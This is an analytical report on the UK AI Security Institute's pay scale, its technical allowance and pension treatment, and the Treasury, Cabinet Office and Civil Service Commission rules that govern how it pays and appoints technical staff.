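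That pattern fits the hiring manager's observation that departments sometimes reduce the allowance when base pay rises, so total pay stays the same. The employee gains a little because more of that total counts towards a pension. The manager also reports that most mortgage lenders ignore these allowances, and advises candidates never to treat one as a promise. Framework allowances are still somewhat safer than individual retention payments, because a cut to a framework affects everybody on it and might bring in the unions, whereas a department can reduce one person's retention payment fairly quietly.

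The allowance appeals to the government partly because departments can withdraw it. If demand for a skill fell, a department that had raised base pay would still have to pay the higher salaries. But an allowance that candidates discount, and that banks won't lend against, does less to attract candidates than the same amount of salary would.

### Why AISI stands outside the framework

AISI advertises technical posts as outside the framework. It tells candidates that this is because the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI safety, advanced AI architectures and robustness (how reliably a model behaves under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). The exclusion makes procedural sense, because the Chief People Officer can approve only roles that match the agreed profiles. But the stated reason is less convincing as a description of all the institute's work, because the capability framework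 already includes machine learning engineers, whose role must overlap with some of what AISI's engineers do.

The funding rule may also have been an obstacle, since a team founded in 2023 would have had no long-standing contractor bill to cut. But the framework's pay levels were probably enough of an obstacle on their own. The Home Office offers new recruits at most £95,600 under the framework, at Grade 6, and AISI's maximum is £49,400 higher.

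## AISI's offer: an ordinary salary plus a technical allowance

AISI has its own pay scale for technical staff, with five levels numbered 3 to 7. At each level a recruit gets roughly the salary of an ordinary civil servant, plus a technical allowance worth between about 60 and 100 per cent of that salary. The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers who attack the safeguards of AI models, which closed on 30 September 2026.

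| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Each level has a single base salary, so AISI can improve an offer within a level only by increasing the allowance. The scale also has gaps, such as the one between £95,000 at the top of level 4 and the next salary up, £105,000. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the whole increase from level 6 to level 7 comes from the allowance. Level 6 starts above the £117,800 maximum for a deputy director.

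On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI explains that the allowance is part of staff's normal pay, that they can spend it however they like, and that "allowance" is a civil service term. People from outside government may take the word to mean an expenses budget.

The scale covers engineers as well as scientists. In July 2026 AISI offered the same five levels in *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, an advert for a software engineer to secure its cloud systems. Applicants did not need a background in security, because AISI expected them to learn much of the subject on the job. AISI kept the post outside the digital pay framework, though most of the work would be familiar to a good cloud engineer elsewhere in government.

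### Base salaries follow the department's grades

AISI's adverts don't say which civil service grade each level corresponds to, but the base salaries match those of its parent department, DSIT, too closely to be a coincidence.

| AISI level | AISI base salary | Likely DSIT grade | DSIT pay range in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £39,850 | Higher executive officer | £36,735–£39,670 |
| 4 | £47,355 | Senior executive officer | £47,355–£52,090 (London) |
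| 5 | £61,620 | Grade 7 | £61,620–£68,570 (London) |
| 6 and 7 | £74,605 | Grade 6 | £69,675–£82,860 |

Two of the matches are exact. The level 4 base equals the London minimum in the Government Digital Service's *Senior Cyber Talent Capability Manager* (2026), a senior executive officer post in DSIT. The level 5 base equals the London minimum in DSIT's *Lead DevOps Engineer* (2026), a Grade 7 post.

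The other two need some inference. The Grade 6 range comes from DSIT's *Head of Government Cyber Implementation*, which does not state a grade, but the person appointed would lead a team of Grade 7s. The range for higher executive officers comes from DSIT's *Commercial Contract Manager*. AISI's level 3 base is £180 above the top of that range, probably because of location. DSIT's London minimum is 6 per cent above the national one for senior executive officers and 8 per cent above it for Grade 7s. AISI's bases are above the lowest salaries in their ranges by similar margins, 8 per cent for level 3 and 7 per cent for levels 6 and 7, so both are probably London minimums too.

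AISI's base salaries also changed at around the same time as DSIT's pay scales. DSIT's *Sovereign AI Fund R&D Delivery Lead* still offered £54,415, the old Grade 7 minimum, in mid-April 2026. DSIT had moved to the new scales by mid-May, judging by the £36,735 salary in its *Sovereign AI Fund Programme Delivery Officer*. AISI used its old base salaries in an April advert and the new ones in *Research Engineer*, from early June.

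The size of the increases is harder to explain. The level 3 base rose by 11.6 per cent, close to the 11.3 per cent rise in DSIT's lowest salary for higher executive officers since October 2025. But the level 5 base rose by 10.4 per cent, while DSIT's lowest Grade 7 salary rose by only 4.5 per cent. AISI had advertised the same base salaries since May 2024, so it may have been catching up with departmental pay awards it had left out of its adverts.

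Other government technologists have the same base salary as a level 5 researcher but much smaller allowances. The NSDC's *Technical Architect (Development and Adoption Technologist)*, a national security technology post advertised in July 2026, paid up to £77,220 in London on a base of £61,620. The Government Digital Service's *Senior Developer* (2026) offered up to £90,495 on the same base. Level 5 at AISI starts at £105,000, so its smallest allowance is about 50% larger than the GDS developer's largest.

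### How AISI places a candidate

Departments normally set a post's grade before they advertise it, and the person hired takes that grade. AISI often advertises one job at several levels and chooses the level once it knows the candidate. Its October 2025 advert for someone to study where AI is heading, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, was open at every level from 3 to 7. The person hired could have earned £65,000 or £145,000, depending on the level.

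The red-team advert was for junior, senior, staff and principal research scientists. Technology companies give the titles "staff" and "principal" to very experienced specialists, who need not manage anyone. AISI did not say how the advert's four titles correspond to its five levels, only that it benchmarks salaries to the scope of the role and the candidate's relevant experience.

AISI gathers evidence about candidates in several stages. In *Research Scientist, AISI* (April 2026), the institute asked for a CV and a personal statement, which its talent team would compare with a list of essential criteria. These included a strong background in machine learning, shown by publications or technical reports, and the ability to design original research. For the red-team post, a typical candidate would then have a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview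 and a final conversation with senior leaders. The tests depend on the job. The AI Safety Institute (2024) gave applicants for senior software engineering posts a coding test and a technical task to do at home.

A "talent partner", the recruiter who looks after a candidate, explains what AISI calls its internal benchmarking. AISI does not publish the benchmarks or say how much the interviews count. "Internal" suggests that AISI compares candidates with its existing staff, but it could also be comparing them with people at other employers.

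This system is less transparent than the Home Office's skills assessment. For someone on the border between levels 4 and 5 at AISI, the decision makes a difference of at least £10,000 a year, and there is no published standard they can use to challenge it. But AISI can recognise unusual research ability without first writing a job profile for it, and it can make a strong applicant a better offer without advertising again at a higher grade.

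### Higher offers for research directors

AISI has also been willing to consider salaries above £145,000. In August 2025 it advertised for a research director to lead one of three technical teams or set up a new one (*Research Director*, 2025). The existing teams worked on safeguards, on cyber and autonomous systems, and on control, meaning ways to limit the harm from an AI system that nobody can fully trust. Candidates typically needed at least five years' experience in modern machine learning research. AISI wrote that its senior technical staff generally earned £105,000 to £145,000, but that "we will consider higher salaries" for this role.

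The advert gave no maximum. The extra money would probably come as a larger allowance, since the base depends on grade, but the advert didn't specify this. A salary above £174,000 would also fall under the Treasury's senior pay control. AISI's 2026 adverts for other technical posts put "most offers" between £65,000 and £145,000, so some offers for those posts may also fall outside the usual range.

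### Pension on the base only

AISI pays an employer pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base salary and nothing on the allowance. In 2025 a level 7 researcher had a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, so the employer contribution was about £19,900 a year. It would have been about £42,000 if it had been calculated on the full £145,000.

The 2026 base of £74,605 raises the pension contribution to about £21,600, still about £20,400 less than 28.97 per cent of total pay. For a researcher, the contribution comes to about 15 per cent of total pay at level 7 and 18 per cent at the bottom of level 3, much less than the 28.97 per cent rate suggests.

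The April 2026 advert for a research scientist could easily have misled candidates about their pension. It stated that the department would contribute £24,624 for someone earning £85,000, which is 28.97 per cent of the whole salary. Calculated only on the level 4 base pay at the time, £42,495, the contribution would have been £12,311. The larger figure is probably a mistake, because it appears in a standard paragraph that DSIT uses for its other posts, where the whole salary is normally base pay.

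AISI seems to have calculated pension contributions on base salary alone from the beginning. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, a news article about AISI's first adverts in November 2023, describes a job with a base salary of £54,710 and a pension contribution of over £14,000. At 27 per cent, the average employer rate that AISI quoted the following spring, the contribution would be £14,772 on the base salary and at least £28,350 on the full salary.

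### The pay range since 2023

AISI's first adverts offered between £85,000 and £135,000. Old adverts survive mainly on job boards, so the record has gaps, but it is complete enough to show the main changes.

| AISI advert | Levels | Total pay | Base salary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Not stated | £85,000–£135,000 | £54,710 (one post) |
| April 2024 | 5 and 6 | £105,000–£135,000 | £54,710 |
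| May 2024 | 4 to 6 | £85,000–£135,000 | £42,495–£68,770 |
| December 2024 | 3 to 6 | £65,000–£135,000 | £35,720–£68,770 |
| October 2025 | 3 to 7 | £65,000–£145,000 | £35,720–£68,770 |
| September 2026 | 3 to 7 | £65,000–£145,000 | £39,850–£74,605 |

The bottom of the range fell by £20,000 during 2024 because AISI began advertising jobs at a new, more junior level 3, while level 4 still started at £85,000. The top rose by £10,000 when AISI added level 7, which was in place by August 2025 at the latest. Pay at the existing levels stayed the same.

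In its April 2024 advert, the AI Safety Institute gave levels 5 and 6 the same base salary of £54,710, so someone on £135,000 had an allowance of £80,290, almost 60 per cent of their pay. By May it had raised the level 6 base to £68,770 and lowered the maximum allowance to £66,230. The total was still £135,000, but £14,060 more of it was pensionable, which added about £3,800 a year to the employer's pension contribution at the 27 per cent rate. AISI had probably moved level 6 from a Grade 7 salary to a Grade 6 one, which would suit the seniority of the people it was trying to hire.

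### A higher base and a smaller allowance

The same thing happened on a smaller scale at every level in 2026. The lowest level 3 offer stayed at £65,000, but its base rose by £4,130, from £35,720 in late 2024 to £39,850 in 2026, and its allowance fell by the same amount, from £29,280 to £25,150.

A new recruit gains from the higher base, which adds almost £1,200 a year to the employer's pension contribution at the current rate. But staff also contribute a percentage of their pensionable pay, so the recruit's take-home pay is slightly lower than it would have been with the old split.

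The official consumer prices index rose 3.2 per cent in the year to November 2025. If it has risen at about 3 per cent a year since then, prices in September 2026 were about 6 per cent higher than in late 2024. AISI would have had to offer about £68,800 to match the £65,000 it offered in late 2024, so its lowest salary has lost about £3,800 a year in today's money. The better pension makes up less than a third of this loss.

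The loss is larger for levels that have existed from the start. On the same assumption, prices rose by about 8.5 per cent between November 2023 and September 2026. The original maximum of £135,000 is equivalent to about £146,500 today, slightly more than the present maximum of £145,000. In real terms, therefore, adding level 7 did not raise the top of the scale, and people at the top of level 6 now get about 8 per cent less than their predecessors.

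These figures describe offers to new recruits. AISI may have treated existing staff differently, for example by letting them keep their allowance when their base pay rose, and anyone who moves up a level gets a large rise anyway. But if AISI reduces existing allowances in the same way, a researcher who stays at one level could receive several annual pay awards with no increase in total pay. Level 7 researchers would be most affected, because their level has a single salary and there is no level above it.

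### Why AISI used an allowance

No published document explains why AISI pays an allowance instead of creating a higher grade. In 2023, The Stack interpreted the allowance as the government trying to "make room around these set bands". That is probably right but incomplete. The several more specific reasons below are inferred from how the package works.

The most important advantage of an allowance is probably that DSIT can pay more for AISI's technical posts without raising pay for the whole grade. Grade 7 is a common grade in DSIT. One of its policy units, AI Opportunities, had the equivalent of almost 34 full-time Grade 7 posts in London in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). Giving all of them the smallest level 5 allowance would cost about £1.5 million a year before pensions for that unit alone, and its staff mostly work on policy.

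In a sense, AISI created a separate grade for AI researchers, since its 2024 adverts list the job grade as "Other" and then give the AISI level. But each level still has an ordinary base salary, so the department can apply its usual pay awards and knows roughly what to pay a researcher who moves to a normal post. This should also help with AISI's transfer to the Cabinet Office, since AISI could adopt the new department's base salaries and adjust the allowances to keep total pay the same.

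AISI can presumably withdraw its allowance, as departments can with most others, though it does not give the conditions in its adverts. It could hardly do this to someone it wanted to keep. A level 7 researcher who lost the allowance would go from £145,000 to £74,605 and could presumably find another job within weeks. The power is more useful when a researcher moves to other work or the government no longer needs the skill. In its early years, AISI could also stop paying in those cases by letting contracts end, because many of its posts were for two years or less.

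The pension saving is fairly small for the institute as a whole. If a hundred researchers were at the bottom of level 5, making their allowances pensionable would cost about £1.3 million a year, or 2 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget. A government willing to add £43,380 to a Grade 7 salary seems unlikely to have refused solely because the pension would cost another £12,600. The saving may have made the case easier to approve, but it does not look like the main reason for the design.

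Finally, an allowance lets AISI hold total pay steady while base salaries rise. Because the pay remit excludes employer pension contributions, moving £4,130 from a researcher's allowance into base pay should add nothing to the total that the remit limits. AISI can therefore keep its base salaries in line with the department's without using up money for other people's pay rises. To keep up with inflation or with the AI companies, however, it must also increase total pay, and a larger allowance normally counts towards the remit.

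## Getting approval: Treasury and Cabinet Office pay controls

The approval a department needs to pay someone more depends on the post's grade and the total pay offered. In the delegated grades, which seem to include most of AISI's technical staff, central controls mostly apply to the overall pay bill. In the Senior Civil Service, and for very high earners at any grade, they also apply to individual salaries.

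### When a new allowance needs permission

A new allowance counts towards the pay remit, which is 3.5 per cent for 2026-27. If the cost fits within that limit, the department needs only its own secretary of state's approval.

The remit mainly restricts an allowance in the year it begins. The Cabinet Office measures each year's increase against a baseline, which is what the department would spend on its expected staff before any pay award. Once an allowance exists, the baseline should therefore include the cost of paying it to new recruits. On this reading, AISI did not need new permission each time it hired another researcher, as long as it had the budget and paid existing rates.

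If a department restructures people's pay because they have moved from another department, the extra cost also counts towards the remit. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office could add such a cost unless AISI adjusts its allowances to offset any rise in base salaries.

### Making a pay flexibility case

A department that needs more than 3.5 per cent can make a pay flexibility case. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury consider such cases only by exception, after the department has tried everything the remit allows. A department that has not used its 3.5 per cent for targeted reform has to explain why.

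A department would usually justify higher pay for technical staff by citing a recruitment and retention problem. It must show with data that the problem is exceptional and severely threatens a service, and that the department pays less than comparable employers. It also has to separate the effect of pay from other reasons for leaving, such as bad management. If it blames poor motivation, it needs evidence, such as staff surveys and exit interviews, that pay is the cause. Officials will ask whether something cheaper than a pay rise would work.

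These tests suit an established team better than a new one. A team with four years of resignations and failed adverts can supply the data, but AISI's predecessor had no such record when it began hiring in 2023. A new team can easily show what competitors pay AI researchers, but that alone does not prove it would fail to recruit, since GDS hired many good people at ordinary salaries.

The case must also be cost neutral in the medium term, so the department has to find savings that cover the higher pay. These can come from using fewer contractors, losing fewer staff, changing terms of employment or working more productively. This is awkward for a research organisation like AISI, because finding a dangerous flaw in a model before release may bring a very large benefit without reducing any department's pay bill. GDS would have had a different difficulty, because most of the savings it claimed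 were in other departments' budgets.

A case goes through the department's HR and finance directors, then its accounting officer (the official, usually the permanent secretary, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending) and secretary of state. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury then assess it, and the Chief Secretary decides. The department should involve its trade unions while preparing the case and can begin formal negotiations once its secretary of state has approved the proposals.

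The Cabinet Office published the 2026-27 rules on 21 May and set a deadline of 31 October for cases, giving departments just over five months. A department that missed the deadline will presumably have to wait for the 2027-28 rules. A pending case for a few dozen engineers could also delay a pay rise for thousands of their colleagues, because a department should not pay its annual award while a case is pending unless the Cabinet Office agrees to an interim award within the remit.

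A department that wanted to copy AISI's pay scale this year would have to present it as a solution to a specific recruitment problem. Otherwise the proposal would look a lot like the capability-based pay that the government is refusing to consider.

### A lighter route for small groups

Officials can approve a case without involving a minister if the group has fewer than 500 full-time equivalent staff and the increase exceeds the group's normal limit by less than 1 percentage point, which means a total of just under 4.5 per cent this year. The Treasury can still refer a case to the Chief Secretary if it considers the proposal novel or contentious.

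AISI easily meets the limit on numbers, but the limit on cost is much harder to meet. For example, a hundred researchers on £105,000 each would earn £10.5 million in total, so the route would allow less than £105,000 of extra spending, or less than £1,050 per researcher. The smallest level 5 allowance adds 70 per cent to base salary. This route therefore could not have created AISI's allowance, though it could help an existing one keep up with prices.

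### Salaries in the Senior Civil Service

Departments need approval to pay a senior civil servant a salary above certain amounts. The table shows who decides under the *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework*.

| Post | Department decides | Central officials decide | Chief Secretary decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deputy director | Up to £117,800 | £117,800–£174,000 | Above £174,000 |
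| Director | Up to £162,500 | £162,500–£174,000 | Above £174,000 |
| Director general | Up to £174,000 | £174,000–£208,100 | Above £208,100 |

Officials in the Cabinet Office's Government People Group decide cases for deputy directors and directors, and the Civil Service Chief Operating Officer decides those for directors general. In every case, the department must apply before it starts hiring. Even within the department's own limits, its accounting officer must sign off salaries of £104,000 or more for a deputy director and £139,000 or more for a director.

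Oddly, under the limits in the table, a £190,000 salary needs a minister's approval for a director but only a senior official's for a director general. The limits follow the pay bands, on the assumption that high pay goes with a large management job.

When AISI advertised for a new director in June 2026, it offered £100,000 to £162,500. The top figure was the maximum for band 2, and DSIT could have paid it without asking the Cabinet Office. The bottom figure was £5,000 below the band's new minimum, so whoever got the job should have started on at least £105,000.

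In principle, AISI could have made its best researchers deputy directors and asked the Cabinet Office to approve pay of £145,000 for each, £27,200 above the band maximum. It would then have needed permission before each recruitment, and the researchers would have held a rank that normally involves managing people. An allowance on a delegated grade avoids both problems.

### Pivotal Role Allowances

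The Pivotal Role Allowance lets departments pay more to keep a deputy director or director without seeking central approval. It has four tests:

- The role is critical to the organisation's strategic goals.
- Leaving the role empty would do disproportionate harm.
- The role needs skills that are not readily available in the civil service.
- There is a genuine risk that the person will leave.

The accounting officer authorises the payment. The department reviews it every six months and reports it to the Cabinet Office every quarter. For specialist jobs, the department should first consult the head of the relevant profession, such as digital or finance. An allowance for a director general needs the Cabinet Secretary's approval.

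Total spending on Pivotal Role Allowances is limited to 0.5 per cent of an organisation's pay bill for senior civil servants, which leaves small organisations very little to spend. Even a department with a hundred senior civil servants earning £100,000 on average could spend only £50,000 in total. Departments can ask the Cabinet Office for a higher limit, especially if they have so few senior staff that 0.5 per cent would be too little to be useful.

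Departments can't use the allowance to attract new staff, although this was one of its original purposes. *Government digital profession given licence to offer £45k a year extra* (Trendall, 2022) describes the allowance created in 2013 as a way to attract and retain people with payments of between £10,000 and £30,000 a year. The current rules set no maximum for an individual payment.

In September 2021 the government agreed to pilot a larger version for digital specialists, covering ten key roles such as chief technology officer and chief information security officer. Deputy directors could get up to £35,000 a year and directors up to £45,000, depending on whether they met agreed milestones. The Cabinet Office intended the pilot to help with recruitment as well as retention, and hoped it would reduce the use of contractors in senior technical posts.

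It is unclear whether any department paid these larger allowances. The amounts were maximums announced when the pilot started, and the 2026-27 rules contain no separate digital allowance. The pilot may have ended, or the government may have decided that removing the cap on the ordinary allowance made it unnecessary. At most, the pilot would have paid £45,000 to each of ten posts, or £450,000 a year in total. That could have helped a department keep a chief technology officer, but it was too little to build a team of engineers.

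A large Pivotal Role Allowance may also need Treasury approval. If the Treasury treats it as an allowance, a director on £162,500 could receive only £11,500 before reaching the £174,000 threshold. If the Treasury treats it as performance pay, because it depends on milestones, the threshold is £25,000. A payment of £45,000 would exceed both figures, so a department should check before promising it.

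### The senior pay control

HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires the Chief Secretary's approval for new appointments with total remuneration above £174,000 or a possible bonus above £25,000. The guidance applies across central government, including many arm's-length bodies, and also covers existing staff whose pay goes above the threshold. The Chief Secretary, a minister, decides on each pay package individually, and there is no absolute maximum.

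Total remuneration includes base salary, fees and allowances, so a department cannot avoid the control by calling part of the salary a technical allowance. It also includes the cost of any pension better than colleagues normally get. It excludes ordinary civil service pensions, bonuses (which have their own threshold) and the repayment of genuine work expenses. Different rules apply to secondees because their own employers may pay part of their salary.

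The Treasury assesses part-time staff on their full-time equivalent pay. Someone paid £100,000 a year to work half the week has a full-time equivalent of £200,000 and needs approval. People who work less than two days a week and receive less than £40,000 in any 12 months are exempt. A professor who advised a department one day a week for £39,000 a year would be exempt, even though the full-time equivalent is £195,000. The exemption gives research bodies a fairly easy way to pay for a small amount of very expensive advice.

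The threshold was £150,000 until June 2025. The Treasury said it raised the threshold because average pay had risen since it set the old figure in 2017 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). It correctly called the increase "below inflation". The threshold rose by 16 per cent, but £150,000 in 2017 was equivalent to roughly £200,000 by mid-2025, so the control still starts at a lower salary in real terms than it did in 2017.

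The same update lowered the limit on annual pay rises without a new case from 9 per cent to 6 per cent for people already above the threshold. But the Treasury also let departments pay a successor up to 2 per cent more without asking again if the Chief Secretary had already approved the role. In November 2025 the Treasury raised this to 5 per cent, as Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval* reported. The Treasury had not explained the November change when the article appeared.

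### How the threshold affects a research team

An AISI engineer at level 7 earns £145,000 including the allowance. That is £29,000 below the threshold for a senior pay case, so AISI does not need one.

A research director on £190,000 would need approval, whether or not the post was in the Senior Civil Service. The department should get it before advertising the salary. Its case must explain what the job involves, why it needs specialist skills and what comparable employers pay. The department is also asked on the form whether it has considered basing the role outside London and what it has done to attract a wide range of candidates. The Treasury wants pay data from independent sources and does not accept headhunters as the main source, presumably because they often earn a percentage of the salary.

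If that director left, the department could offer a successor up to £199,500 without a new case. It would compare the offer with the pay of the last permanent holder, not a temporary replacement, and notify the Treasury within a month of the appointment. The exemption would not apply if the Chief Secretary had attached conditions to the original approval. Read literally, the rule would allow the department to use the exemption again and offer the next successor up to £209,475.

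An annual award of 6 per cent could also raise the research director's pay to £201,400 without the Chief Secretary's approval, though any annual limit on pay for that grade would still apply. But a move to lead a different team would count as a new appointment. AISI reorganises its research as AI develops, so it might need a second approval to pay the same person the same salary in another post.

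Someone on £170,000 could cross the £174,000 threshold through an annual award without the department making a case, because the Treasury exempts awards of up to 6 per cent. But the role would still lack the Chief Secretary's approval, so the department would need a full case to pay a successor above the threshold.

### Applying, negotiating and advertising

A civil service department gets agreement from its accounting officer, permanent secretary and minister, then submits its case through the Cabinet Office. It should allow at least three weeks for a decision once the case reaches the Treasury. The whole process takes longer, because those three weeks do not include getting agreement inside the department or answering the Cabinet Office's questions. In an exceptional, urgent case, the department can contact officials before it has all the information.

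The approved salary is a maximum. The department can also request a higher reserve amount for an exceptional candidate, but it must not advertise the reserve. If it has approval for £190,000 with a reserve up to £210,000, for example, the advert can mention only £190,000. This rule stops the reserve from becoming the normal salary, but it may also deter the exceptional candidates the reserve is meant for. If the preferred candidate asks for more than the approved amount, the department has to apply again before making the appointment.

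A department can advertise a job without stating a salary, particularly if it hopes to appoint someone below the £174,000 threshold, but it must not promise more than that without the Chief Secretary's approval. This may explain why the AI Security Institute gave no maximum salary when it advertised for a research director in August 2025. The advert does not show whether the institute had asked for permission to exceed the threshold.

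An organisation that expects to make many such appointments can ask for a delegation, which lets it approve them itself, but wanting to pay above the threshold is not a sufficient reason for one. The Treasury normally limits the number of posts or their total cost, requires regular reports and sets an end date. It expects organisations to base proposed salaries on the lower quartile of private sector pay (three-quarters of comparable people earn more than this), though they can argue for a different benchmark. Even the lower quartile could be very high for AI researchers, given the multimillion-dollar packages that The New York Times reported.

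Nobody appointed under a delegation should normally earn more than the chief executive, but it is unclear whose pay would set that limit for AISI's researchers. AISI's director earns at most £162,500 on the advertised scale, so if the Treasury treated the director as the chief executive, a delegation could not be used for any salary above £174,000. Because AISI is part of a department, the permanent secretary might be the appropriate comparison instead.

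If a department breaches the control, the Chief Secretary can take up to five times the person's remuneration from its budget. For an unauthorised salary of £190,000, that is up to £950,000. The National Audit Office may also qualify the department's accounts, which means formally recording a problem with them, and the Public Accounts Committee may then ask questions. Departments can be penalised even if they did not know the rules, and they are responsible for breaches by the bodies they oversee.

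### How AISI's allowance was authorised

No business case, approval letter or ministerial answer authorising AISI's technical allowance appears to be public, and departmental accounts and freedom of information releases do not appear to show who approved it. The approval probably did not come under the Chief People Officer's power to approve digital pay framework cases, because the posts are outside that framework.

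AISI has advertised for a pay and reward lead to work on the technical allowance, prepare cases for senior pay and help develop "non-standard reward approaches" with DSIT and other parts of government. AISI describes these in the advert as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The advert suggests that AISI is still discussing changes to its pay with other parts of government, but does not say who agreed to the original scheme.

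The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI gained another special permission, which gave it more freedom to appoint people without open competition in return for regular reporting and monitoring. That permission covers how AISI chooses people, not what it pays them.

Three explanations for the allowance seem possible. DSIT may have fitted it into its own remit in 2023, when the team was small. Twenty allowances of £50,000 would have cost £1 million, which would then have become part of the baseline for later years. The Chief Secretary may instead have approved a pay flexibility case, or ministers may have agreed a special arrangement when they set up the taskforce, which had the Prime Minister's personal support. Treasury officials probably knew about the allowance in any case, because it was unusual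 for an allowance to be bigger than the base salary. A freedom of information request for the original business case might show which explanation is correct.

The senior pay control probably did not formally apply to staff on the standard scale. The £135,000 maximum that The Stack reported in 2023 was well below the £150,000 threshold then in force. The current maximum of £145,000 is only £5,000 below that threshold. Staying under it would have spared AISI from applying for approval for each senior researcher, but there is no evidence that AISI chose the figure for this reason. AISI has kept the £145,000 maximum for more than a year since the threshold rose to £174,000, so there must now be another reason for not raising it.

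### The case for control, and the problem of delay

The Treasury defends the senior pay control as a way to get value for money while still recruiting good people. It also wants pay to be consistent across grades and asks departments to consider the effect on the rest of the public sector. For example, if AISI pays engineers more than GDS does for similar work, some of its recruits may come from GDS and leave vacancies there, in which case the government pays more without gaining any engineers.

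This argument is weaker for researchers whom no other department employs. If AISI hires someone from an AI company, the government gains a skill it did not have. But AISI uses the same pay scale for engineers and researchers, so the Treasury has reason to examine the whole scale, even if it accepts that researchers are a special case.

The main drawback of the controls is delay. The Cabinet Office seems to accept that approvals have been too slow, since it has reduced the number of ministers who must approve a pay flexibility case and introduced the small-group route to speed up decisions. It also warned departments that cases submitted near the October deadline might take longer. AISI lists "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues" as a measure of success for its pay and reward lead, which suggests that its managers want quicker decisions too.

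Delay does the most harm when a candidate already has another offer. An AI company can raise its offer in a day, whereas a department that has reached its approved maximum has to apply again and wait at least three more weeks. AISI can avoid this wait for most of its technical staff because it has a standing pay scale below the threshold. It can offer someone £145,000 as soon as it has chosen them, apparently without asking the Treasury, but an offer of £175,000 needs a minister's approval.

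## Appointing people quickly: exceptions, fixed terms and secondments

AISI can name a salary on the day it chooses someone, but departments usually take much longer than a day to choose. In 2024 AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment. The Commission reported that leading AI specialists were used to going from application to first day in about a week. Few people can leave a job at a week's notice, so getting a firm offer quickly probably matters more than starting quickly. A candidate with one offer may not wait two months for another, even if it pays better.

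An ordinary civil service competition can't move at that speed. In April 2026 AISI was using one to recruit for a technical post, advertised as *Research Engineer, AISI*. The advert had up to three weeks left to run, and AISI had not yet set interview dates.

### The legal default and the exceptions to it

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* sets out the procedures for doing so. A department advertises the job, assesses all the applicants against the same criteria and appoints the best. This takes time, but makes it hard for ministers and managers to give public jobs to their friends.

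Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission "except" appointments from this requirement if the needs of the civil service justify it, or to support a government employment scheme. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, of which these matter most to a research team:

- Exception 1: temporary appointments.
- Exception 3: secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff.
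- Exception 4: highly specialist skills.
- Exception 5: former civil servants.
- Exception 10: making some temporary appointees permanent.

Appointments by exception are a small but normal part of recruitment. They made up 4,498 of 60,544 appointments in 2024-25, or about 7 per cent (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

Departments can make most appointments by exception without asking the Civil Service Commission, usually for up to two years. But the Commission must approve in advance any exception at director level (pay band 2) or above, and any exception at a lower grade if the salary reaches the director minimum. That minimum was £93,000 when the Civil Service Commission (2021) explained the rule to departments, and has been £105,000 since April 2026.

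AISI's level 5 starts at exactly £105,000. The Commission seems to count the technical allowance as well as the base salary, because its lists of appointments at director-level pay include research engineers. DSIT can therefore appoint a level 4 researcher by exception on its own authority. It needs the Commission's permission for anyone at level 5 or above, so the pay AISI offers to compete with private employers has made its best candidates slower to appoint.

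DSIT was already using its own powers to appoint more junior staff. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists five AISI technical staff whom the department appointed by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024. Four were senior executive officers and one was a Grade 7, which fits the likely match between AISI's levels and DSIT's grades.

It was an awkward time to ask for more freedom, because that summer the new Labour government faced accusations of "cronyism" over a handful of senior appointments of people with links to the party (Brecknell, 2024, *Appointments row*). The Civil Service Commission checked the 550 exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August. Its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) reports that the Commission was "largely satisfied" with how departments approved them, but found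 that some had asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner.

The same review gives an example very close to AISI's problem. A department needed a systems engineer who could run untrusted code safely in an isolated environment. None of its staff could do this and it could not match industry salaries, so it brought someone in on a short secondment. But elsewhere in the review, the Commission criticised a few departments for using financial reasons to justify an exception. A department that wants to avoid this criticism should explain why an open competition would fail, not just that the right person is expensive.

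### How class approvals work

In its business case, DSIT argued mainly that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal, and that the jobs needed AI skills that other parts of government did not have. In response, the Commission and AISI tried out a new arrangement called a class approval.

For an ordinary exception, the department finds a candidate and then asks the Civil Service Commission to approve the appointment. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees the conditions before the candidates are known. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* distinguishes this from a bulk approval, which covers a group of people the department has already named. The 2010 Act allows exceptions for "descriptions of appointments" as well as for particular ones, so class approvals did not require a change in the law.

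AISI's conditions covered the type of role and the method of selection, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. If an appointment met these conditions, AISI could make it and report it afterwards. The Commission monitored these reports and publishes the names of people appointed at director level or on equivalent pay.

The pilot began with a few posts. After AISI improved its assessments and reporting, the Commission expanded the pilot and let DSIT make more exceptions. The Commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Most of the risk in an appointment by exception comes from weak selection or favouritism, and several rounds of technical tests are a reasonable protection against both. The main loss when a department does not hold an open competition is that some people never hear about the job, and the tests do less to address that.

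The Civil Service Commission's account of the pilot is a success story from the regulator and AISI themselves, and it does not include how long AISI now takes to hire someone. In August 2026 the Commission began publishing monthly figures on how quickly it deals with requests for exceptions. These figures will not show AISI's hiring time either, because a class approval removes the need for a separate request each time.

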